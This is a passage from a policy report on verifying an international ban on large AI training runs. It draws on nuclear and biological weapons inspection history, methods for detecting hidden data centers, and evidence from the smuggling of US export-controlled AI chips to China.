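Even so, American officials had a fairly good idea of what was happening. Pabian, who followed the program for the US Department of Energy, writes in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995) that after 1977 few people doubted South Africa's intentions or abilities, and the open question was how far the program had got. In 1988 the South Africans put a metal shed over one of the test shafts and reopened the shaft. They disguised the area as a bombing range, with fiberglass tanks. The CIA reportedly noticed anyway, because it had kept the site on a short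 list of places to watch.

Satellites could find a test site but could not show how many bombs were in a vault. South Africa's President F. W. de Klerk revealed the number in March 1993, 16 months after IAEA inspectors had arrived to check the country's nuclear material. He did not have to tell them about weapons that no longer existed.

The inspectors took 21 months to satisfy themselves that South Africa had declared everything, even with the government's help. The enrichment plant had left more than 270 cylinders of waste uranium, which contained far more uranium-235 than the bombs. Nobody had measured the waste accurately, so a small error in accounting for it could have hidden enough material for a weapon. Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, write that the work also required access to closed plants and old operating records. A government hiding material would presumably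 have given inspectors much less access to both.

### Libya: caught through its supplier

Libya's safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980, according to an IAEA resolution sent to the UN Security Council (2004). In 1995 the Libyan government revived its secret nuclear work anyway. It had much less scientific talent than Iraq, so it bought centrifuges and bomb designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who ran an international black market in nuclear technology. Libya ordered about 10,000 advanced centrifuges but never got beyond small test assemblies.

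Libya's nuclear program was exposed because it bought from Khan, whose communications American intelligence was monitoring. The Washington Times (2004) reported that in early October 2003 the National Security Agency received an intercept about Khan and an associate, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, who worked with a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya. That month Western authorities stopped a ship bound for Libya and seized the centrifuge parts on board. In December Libya announced that it would give up the program and let inspectors in.

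George Tenet, then head of the CIA, called intelligence "the key that opened the door" to Libya's secret programs, and Tobey (2017) agrees in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*. But Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, before the ship sailed. It wanted an end to sanctions, so the seizure may have hastened its decision to disarm rather than caused it.

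Arms Control Today reports that the search of the ship also missed a second container of advanced centrifuge parts, although the searchers knew what they were looking for. The intelligence agencies knew fairly accurately what equipment Libya had bought, but they knew less about what Libya could do with it. Officials who tracked a country's AI chips could easily end up in the same position.

### Biopreparat: a ban without inspectors

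The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its program. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other medical products and secretly worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and the whole Soviet program, including the military's own laboratories, about 60,000. The larger figure is more than twice the number of people who worked on Iraq's nuclear program.

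Western governments had some clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and said so publicly in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The question remained open until the early 1990s, when Russian and American researchers mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

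The accident pointed to the military, but Western intelligence agencies still largely missed the civilian network. They learned of it in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then, the program had been growing for about 16 years. When British and American experts toured several institutes in January 1991, their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

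Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of a program. Mutual inspections might have made the Soviet program harder to hide and would have weakened one of the arguments for it.

The biological case is in some ways closer to AI than the nuclear ones. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and one building can switch between the two, much as a data center can switch between permitted and forbidden work. Satellite pictures of such a building show very little, and outsiders learned what was happening in this case only when an insider explained it.

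### How good is the record?

Baker's review of nuclear arms control is more encouraging than these four stories. It covers bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, Baker finds that the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors failed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original safeguards agreement was weak on its own. Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under it without the IAEA noticing. Yet no country is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the treaty, though North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. Nor has any country tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. Countries that wanted a bomb evidently preferred to build at undeclared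 sites, which suggests that inspections at declared sites were an obstacle.

The strong system adds the Additional Protocol to the same agreement. Baker finds that only Iran pursued nuclear weapons while applying both, and inspectors did detect undeclared work there. A single success is very weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system that caught only half of all violators would have a 50 percent chance of a perfect record after one attempt and a 12.5 percent chance after three.

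The system may have deterred countries, which would explain why there were few attempts. But governments choose whether to accept the protocol, and one that plans to cheat has a good reason to refuse, so the countries that signed may have been the ones least interested in a bomb.

The most serious problem with this evidence is that it includes only programs that were discovered. We therefore cannot use these four cases to estimate how many programs stayed secret. They may also make detection look quicker than it is, because a program that stays secret for 50 years is missing from the data during that time.

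Baker offers two reasons to think few successful nuclear programs remain hidden. Governments usually want others to know they have the bomb, because a secret weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige. And new leaders may reveal their predecessors' programs, as de Klerk and Yeltsin did. The first reason seems weaker for AI, because a government could use a very capable system to break into foreign computers or speed up its weapons research without telling anyone it had one.

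Baker's review counts violations that monitors missed but not false alarms. Both errors occurred in Iraq, where intelligence agencies missed a real weapons program and later reported one that did not exist. By the end of 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of weapons material, according to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because of intelligence that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. An American commission later found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about those programs, the Arms Control Association reported. An AI ban enforced with threats would need to avoid both errors, but greater suspicion makes false alarms more likely even as it reduces missed violations.

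### Would the same methods work for AI?

Baker is cautiously optimistic that similar methods would work for AI, at least for training runs that need thousands of specialized chips. Companies and governments would object to inspections because of secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent, but they eventually accepted nuclear inspections despite the same objections. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missiles were. The IAEA's verification work cost about $150 million in 2022, very little compared with what companies spend on AI.

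This optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing a company's data or software. Nuclear inspectors never had to solve that problem, because they can weigh a container of uranium without learning anyone's trade secrets.

AI chips are also very different from nuclear materials. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare, emit radiation and have few uses, while manufacturers sell AI chips by the million and nearly all of them are used lawfully. MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, which about 390 H100s running at full speed could complete in a month. If inspectors were responsible for 10 million H100s and lost track of only one in a thousand, the missing 10,000 would be enough for about 25 such runs at once.

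The inspectors in South Africa faced a similar problem, because a small forbidden quantity of uranium could go undetected within the measurement error of a much larger stock. Chips are easier to count than uranium gas, which sticks to pipes and leaks away, and they can carry serial numbers. But they are hard to track because there are so many chips and owners, and because many chips were sold before anyone thought of registering them.

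Inspectors can also detect enrichment by wiping surfaces in a plant with a cloth and testing it for uranium particles, but a chip used for a month of forbidden training looks the same afterward as one that was not. Trained AI models are harder to control than bombs, too. South Africa could prove that it had destroyed its bombs by accounting for the uranium in them, but a model is a file that its owner can copy and keep.

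Time may be the greatest difference between these weapons programs and AI development. Iraq worked for nine years without producing a bomb, so discovery in the ninth year was still early enough. A developer who already has the chips may need only months for a training run. If monitors took as long as they did to discover Iraq's program or Biopreparat, they would find the project long after it had finished. But someone has to collect and install the chips first, which gives monitors more time if they are watching for that.

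Some of the differences favor the AI inspectors. A large data center needs a great deal of electricity, although Tarmiya shows that inspectors shouldn't rely on this too heavily. The plant had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to supply more than 100,000 H100s with their cooling and other equipment, yet nobody recognized the plant's purpose until inspectors walked through the building. Today's analysts have much better satellite coverage and know what a data center looks like. But a project with 390 chips would need less than a megawatt, so it would be far less conspicuous.

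The supply chain is probably the best reason for optimism about detecting secret AI projects. Iraq and South Africa largely escaped export controls because they could make the crucial equipment themselves from ordinary parts. Libya could not, and its dependence on one supplier led to its exposure. A secret AI project would be more like Libya's program, since very few companies can manufacture advanced chips. Baker notes that uranium and the equipment to process it come from many more places. The supply chain helps mainly with tracking chips that have not yet left the factory.

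*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with what AI inspectors would need and discusses three in detail. Its ratings of how soon each tool could be in use are one researcher's judgment.

Krawec gives the highest rating to a shared database of public information. The IAEA has one that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating because they depend on the companies' willingness to report. Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data center get the lowest rating. They would require an international body with the power to demand them.

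Nuclear safeguards are built on the inventory, and the database is the tool that governments could most easily do without. Thorne recalls that newspapers had speculated about secret work in Iraq for years, but nobody had hard information. A database would have collected the speculation and might have helped someone decide where to look, provided that inspectors then had the right to go there. Krawec recommends comparing public information with companies' own reports and with inspections, as the IAEA does, rather than using a database alone.

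Detection methods also have to keep up with methods of hiding. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe this contest with a simple formula:

advantage of the hider = ability to conceal − ability to detect

They set the ability to conceal a nuclear program at 20 today and the ability to detect one at 50, so the hider's advantage starts at −30. These index numbers are judgments, not measurements. The important assumption is that concealment improves smoothly, and very quickly at first, because commercial AI and manufacturing tools help people who want to hide a weapons program, while detection improves in steps, usually after a crisis. If the ability to conceal doubled twice while detection stood still, the hider's advantage would go from −30 to +30.

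The second half of Allison and Herzog's argument about nuclear weapons also applies directly to a ban on AI. Iraq's program was discovered in 1991, the model Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and many countries have still not adopted it. The delay was tolerable because Iraq had not finished its bomb. If a secret AI project succeeded before anyone found it, there might be no chance to improve monitoring afterward.

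For this reason, Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system but giving it flexible powers from the beginning. The IAEA could introduce some improvements, such as new inspection equipment, by a majority vote. Changes that each country had to ratify separately took years longer.

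## Could inspectors and intelligence agencies find a hidden AI data center?

Iraq and Libya did their secret nuclear work away from the buildings that inspectors visited, and a government breaking an AI ban would probably do the same. Monitors would therefore have to find undeclared data centers. Their chances depend mainly on a data center's size, and the simplest measure of size is electricity use.

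### How much power would a hidden site need?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts (MW) of power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate closer to 150 MW, of which the chips use about 70 MW. The table scales the 130 MW figure to larger and smaller numbers of chips.

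| H100s | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 12,000 |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 120,000 |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 600,000 |

Data centers of 13 MW are common. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, and more than 80 percent of the electricity data centers used at the time went to non-AI work. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a higher figure of 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers for China alone in 2023, presumably because the Chinese category includes smaller sites. By either count, monitors would have to pick out a site with 10,000 H100s from hundreds of lawful ones that use similar amounts of power.

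Newer chips make hidden data centers harder to find because they need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, the work of 10,000 H100s would need about 3 MW instead of 13 MW.

How easily a secret data center could be found depends heavily on whose chips the project can get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, estimates in *Meta Eagle Mountain* that this American site has the computing power of 151,000 H100s and uses 133 MW, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW, also without cooling, for the equivalent of only 81,000 H100s at a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips. The Chinese site needs about 2.4 times as much power for the same computing, so a secret project that had to rely on such chips would be easier to notice.

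### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had used commercial satellite images and public records to locate an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

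An intelligence agency has better satellites and could presumably find more sites. But most of the owners in Epoch AI's database were not hiding. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after a New York Times article mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project would offer fewer such leads.

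Construction can give many months of warning. Workers began clearing land at the Horinger site in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI used the blur of turning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to judge that buildings were in use. However, the work had begun with an official ceremony, so nobody had to find the site by satellite.

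Images show buildings and equipment but not chips. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units, and thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. But it once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site and estimated 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can each house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

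The method becomes unreliable somewhere below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual visible features. By the arithmetic above, 50 MW can power about 38,000 H100s. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

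Infrared images can also reveal a data center's heat, which is hard to suppress because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Friedland (2025) has explored using the American satellite Landsat 8 to measure the temperature of data centers. According to Teague and colleagues, each pixel of its heat images is 100 meters across. That is a larger area than many buildings occupy, and clouds often block the view. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, has a resolution of 3.5 meters. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, its operator, SatVu, advertises heat images as a way to tell whether a data center is running.

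Heat detection could be very useful once analysts suspect a particular building. It is less useful for finding a hidden data center, because bakeries, steelworks and ordinary data centers also give off heat.

Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a data center on the seabed. They concluded that satellites would probably not detect its heat in most coastal waters, but that monitors would have a good chance of noticing its construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Repairs would also create traffic. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues consider a seabed site much harder to build and hide than one on land.

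### Power lines, fuel and suppliers

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the optimistic case for detection. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much power as a small city. The transmission lines that supply it are almost always above ground, and burying them takes a lot of visible digging. A site that generated its own power from diesel would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day for 10,000 advanced chips and 20 for 200,000. (One truck seems too low for the 13 MW in the table, and two would be closer.) Twenty trucks a day would attract attention, but one or two might not.

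Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal smaller sites. They estimate that 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, which they consider too little to be a useful signal. A government can ask its own grid operator which customers use the most electricity, but foreign analysts usually have to infer this from power lines and substations, which did not reveal the Iraqi plant at Tarmiya.

Suppliers' records count equipment rather than buildings. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should focus on tracking chips because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. If a country bought 50,000 chips and inspectors could find only 40,000, they would know something was wrong even if no satellite had photographed the hidden site. In principle, this works for a site of any size. But it misses chips that left the factory before tracking began or that smugglers diverted, and it does not reveal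 where the hidden site is.

Records of other equipment are less informative because the makers of transformers, generators and cooling units also supply factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might be distinctive, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise it.

Spending may also reveal a hidden data center. Epoch AI's cost model puts a data center at about $38 billion per 1,000 MW of computing equipment, so a 13 MW site would cost around half a billion dollars. A private company would struggle to spend that much without banks and auditors noticing, but a large government could hide the expense in a military budget.

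### Inspectors and informants

An inspector inside a building can quickly recognize a data center and then check whether its chips are specialized for AI. Choosing which building to inspect and getting permission to enter are harder. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities, 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 28 years to visit 500 data centers once each. Some of these would be military or intelligence sites, where governments would be most reluctant to admit foreigners.

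Human sources can lead inspectors to a hidden data center even if the building is small. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work among their six main layers of verification, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. But they rate the effectiveness of all three human methods as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

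If each of 100 people had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. Each person's chance may be far lower than 1 percent in a government project with carefully chosen staff. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for years, though it employed tens of thousands of people. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against governments.

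### Combining weak signals

None of these methods has to work well alone. If five independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of catching a hidden site in a given year, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so together they have a 67 percent chance of catching it. Over two years, that chance rises to 89 percent. If the project needs only six months, the chance of catching it falls to 43 percent.

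In practice, the same circumstances can defeat several detection methods at once, so the methods are not independent. A site with low power use is hard to find from satellite images, heat or grid data. A government that controls its officials, suppliers and press can weaken whistleblowing, purchase records and inspections.

Suppose that half of all hidden sites are invisible to every method, and that each method has a 40 percent chance per year of catching each of the other sites. Each method still catches 20 percent of all sites on average, but the five together catch only 46 percent in a year, instead of the 67 percent they would catch if they failed independently. More methods of the same kind, or more years of searching, could not raise the figure above 50 percent. Monitors would gain more from one method with different weaknesses, such as a record of every chip leaving the factory, than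 from another satellite.

Using more detection methods also produces more false alarms. A method that wrongly flags 2 percent of lawful sites will flag ten out of 500. Five independent methods with this error rate will together flag about 48. Monitors can reduce false alarms by acting only when two methods agree, but they will then miss more violations.

| When monitors raise an alarm | Chance of catching a hidden site in a year | False alarms among 500 lawful sites |
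|---|---|---|
| Any one of five methods flags the site | 67% | 48 |
| At least two of five methods flag it | 26% | 2 |

These percentages are invented, but any set of imperfect methods involves the same trade-off. With one hidden site among the 500 lawful ones, only about one alarm in eight would be genuine under the stricter rule, so it would be reckless to punish a country on that basis. A sensible monitoring body would use the looser rule to decide where to look more closely, then send inspectors before accusing anyone. That could mean dozens of short-notice inspections a year, more than the United States and Russia ever accepted from each other under the nuclear arrangement Rahman cites.

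### Training spread over many sites

This section has so far assumed that the hidden project occupies a single building. Developers prefer to use one site because chips that train a model together usually have to exchange enormous amounts of data with little delay. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and then exchange a compressed record of the changes to their copies of the model. This wastes some computing power, but it allows the groups to be far apart.

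*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two forms of distributed training. In one, a large company links several of its data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a developer could spread a 10,000 MW training run over 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. This would hardly make the sites harder for a monitor to find, because each would use more than 400 MW on average.

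In the other form, many people pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used by the largest such projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. At the end of 2025 they still used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional runs, which were growing about fivefold a year. According to the article, much larger internet runs are technically feasible, but volunteers will probably not gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

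A lag of that size is reassuring only if the ban is limited to the very largest models. Rahman identifies Covenant-72B, trained over the internet and published in 2026, as the largest run using the main family of these methods, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is tiny by commercial standards but almost half the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. At 20-fold growth a year, such projects would pass the treaty's limit in about three months.

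A volunteer project that recruits in public is easy to find. A government that already has the chips and divides them among small sites is harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart think that if a government split 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers, with 5,000 in each, it could probably hide each one. The sites would use about 130 MW in total, but none would use more than 7 MW.

Rahman's model suggests that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site too small to require registration. The evidence is strongest for the lowest threshold, the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, which is about twice the compute of the Covenant-72B run. The results are less certain for the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a California law, which are about 20 and 200 times the compute of that run. The underlying experiments trained at most 16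 copies of a model in parallel, and Rahman's calculations extrapolate to up to 250 times as many.

Dividing a project among several sites also gives monitors more chances to find part of it. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, monitors would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Rahman notes that a single site may contain evidence that exposes the rest. More sites require more staff, deliveries and repairs, and the project needs more chips in total because it runs less efficiently.

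For this reason Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections. Rahman also recommends that registration rules count a site's memory as well as its computing speed. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to have very little effect, even against private groups. Rahman gives the best rating to a registry that can check where chips are (high against private groups, medium against governments), but most chips already in use lack the features for such checks.

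### Which sites would monitors find?

Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find a new site with 100,000 H100s or more, most likely during construction. According to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, governments could find every relevant data center as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart also think such a site would probably be detectable. These judgments apply to American chips of the H100 generation. As chips improve, the same computing power will fit into a less conspicuous site.

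Whether analysts would notice a site with about 10,000 to 100,000 H100s depends largely on the building. They have a reasonable chance of noticing a new campus with its own substation, but they could easily overlook an existing data center or factory that had changed its use. Images and power data are unlikely to reveal a site with fewer than 10,000 unless someone has already told analysts where to look, so monitors would have to rely on chip records and informants. Sites of this size are still a concern because 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in roughly four months. That is 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and more than the 6.6 × 10^25 that Rahman cites as an estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

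The sources are more confident about finding large sites than small ones, and none of them has tested its methods on a government that was trying to hide an AI data center. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes its proposals as "sketches and guesses". Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect satellites and spying to reveal only the broad shape of another country's investment in computing and power. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training spread over many sites will work well, which means any agreement would have to cover small data centers too.

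Governments could replace some of this guesswork with evidence before signing a treaty. Baker and colleagues want independent teams to try to defeat proposed verification systems. For example, one government agency could set up several small AI data centers without announcing them, and analysts from another agency could have a year to find them.

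## What have controls on AI chip exports shown about tracking chips?

Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the largest test so far of tracking AI chips, and the best available estimates are that smugglers have moved several hundred thousand chips past the controls.

### The rules since 2022

The first controls date from October 7, 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that tightened them a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued the rule.

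Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 too, and Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The US government relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

President Trump next agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to half the number sold for use in the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. Nvidia still may not sell China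 chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

The Biden administration also announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS does not enforce this system, but exporters still need a license to supply chips anywhere outside the United States to a company headquartered in China.

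### How many chips got through?

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried, and said the number would ideally be in the tens or hundreds (CNAS, 2023). Two years later, its researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

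The most detailed newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), uses two methods. The first counts chips leaving lawful supply chains. Court cases and news investigations describe nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

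The two approaches give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which Epoch AI combines into an estimate of 660,000. The table compares this estimate with the CNAS figure and one from an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology.

| Source | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
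| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its gray market on the CNAS method.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's middle guess is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of it, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If half of the 300,000 chips allegedly smuggled to China got there, that rate implies a total of 600,000. A detection rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent fewer than 200,000.

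AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a more recent and higher figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says that more than 1,500 megawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip used as much power as an H100, that would be more than a million chips.

### How smugglers moved the chips

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. According to the indictment, the defendants arranged sales to a company that had no room for so many servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to that company.

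The prosecutors also allege that the defendants used dummy servers and forged documents to fool auditors, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Dummy servers could also fool an inspector who counts machines without checking what is inside them.

The timing is also discouraging, since the indictment traces $510 million worth of the servers to China in April and May 2025, at least ten months before the charges became public. All the chips in the alleged scheme, working together at full speed, could perform 10^26 operations in just over a week.

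Smaller groups used simpler methods. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a case in which workers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". That group exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and one defendant pleaded guilty. In another case, prosecutors say a California company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia and was paid by firms in Hong Kong and China instead of the supposed buyers. Epoch AI estimates that this case involved about 1,600 H100s.

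Bloomberg journalists raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, by reporting that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only 86,000 at its sites. Nuclear inspectors look for this kind of gap. Here it may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 chips went to China. American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

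Even records at the factory can be wrong. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made a key part of an AI processor for Huawei, a Chinese company under a strict US export ban. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that another Chinese firm, Sophgo, had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if for its own products. TSMC knew how many parts it had made but not whom they were for. Monitors who track chips from the factory would also have to verify the customers.

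### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was having about 36,000 Blackwell chips installed for its use in Malaysia. Those chips would equal about 90,000 H100s by the conversion Epoch AI appears to use. Alibaba also reportedly trained its latest models in Southeast Asia.

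BIS moved to close this gap with a rule on November 19, 2026. A data center abroad needs a license if it uses advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

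The gap that let developers use chips remotely stayed open for four years after the first export controls. A treaty that regulated only the location of chips would have the same gap, because a developer can run a training project from another continent.

### Weak penalties and few inspectors

The congressional committee concludes that enforcement does not deter smugglers. Prosecutors find it very hard to prove that someone knowingly broke the export rules. The law also caps civil penalties at low amounts, so exporters have little reason to investigate their customers and may treat a fine as a business expense.

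Fines would have to be large to deter smuggling. According to Epoch AI, smuggled equipment may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so servers bought for $100 million could bring a profit of $50 million to $100 million before expenses. If the authorities catch a quarter of violators, the fine has to be four times the profit, or $200 million to $400 million, to cancel out the average gain. The threat of prison also deters smugglers, but only those whom American authorities can arrest.

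The House Select Committee on the CCP also says export enforcement has too few resources. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to regulate every kind of sensitive export, and the servers in the Super Micro case were worth 13 times that amount.

Checks after a sale are another weakness. American officials need advance permission from the Chinese authorities to check chipmaking machines in China. Visits can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the officials. By comparison, nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol usually require only 24 hours' notice.

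Diplomacy can weaken the rules too. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, which would make shell companies less useful for evading them. It has since suspended the rule until January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### Registries and location checks

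A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, and owners would have to report each sale. Inspectors could then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. A small sample can reveal a large theft. If 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips were missing, a random sample of ten would include at least one missing chip 99 percent of the time. But if only one chip in a thousand were missing, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft.

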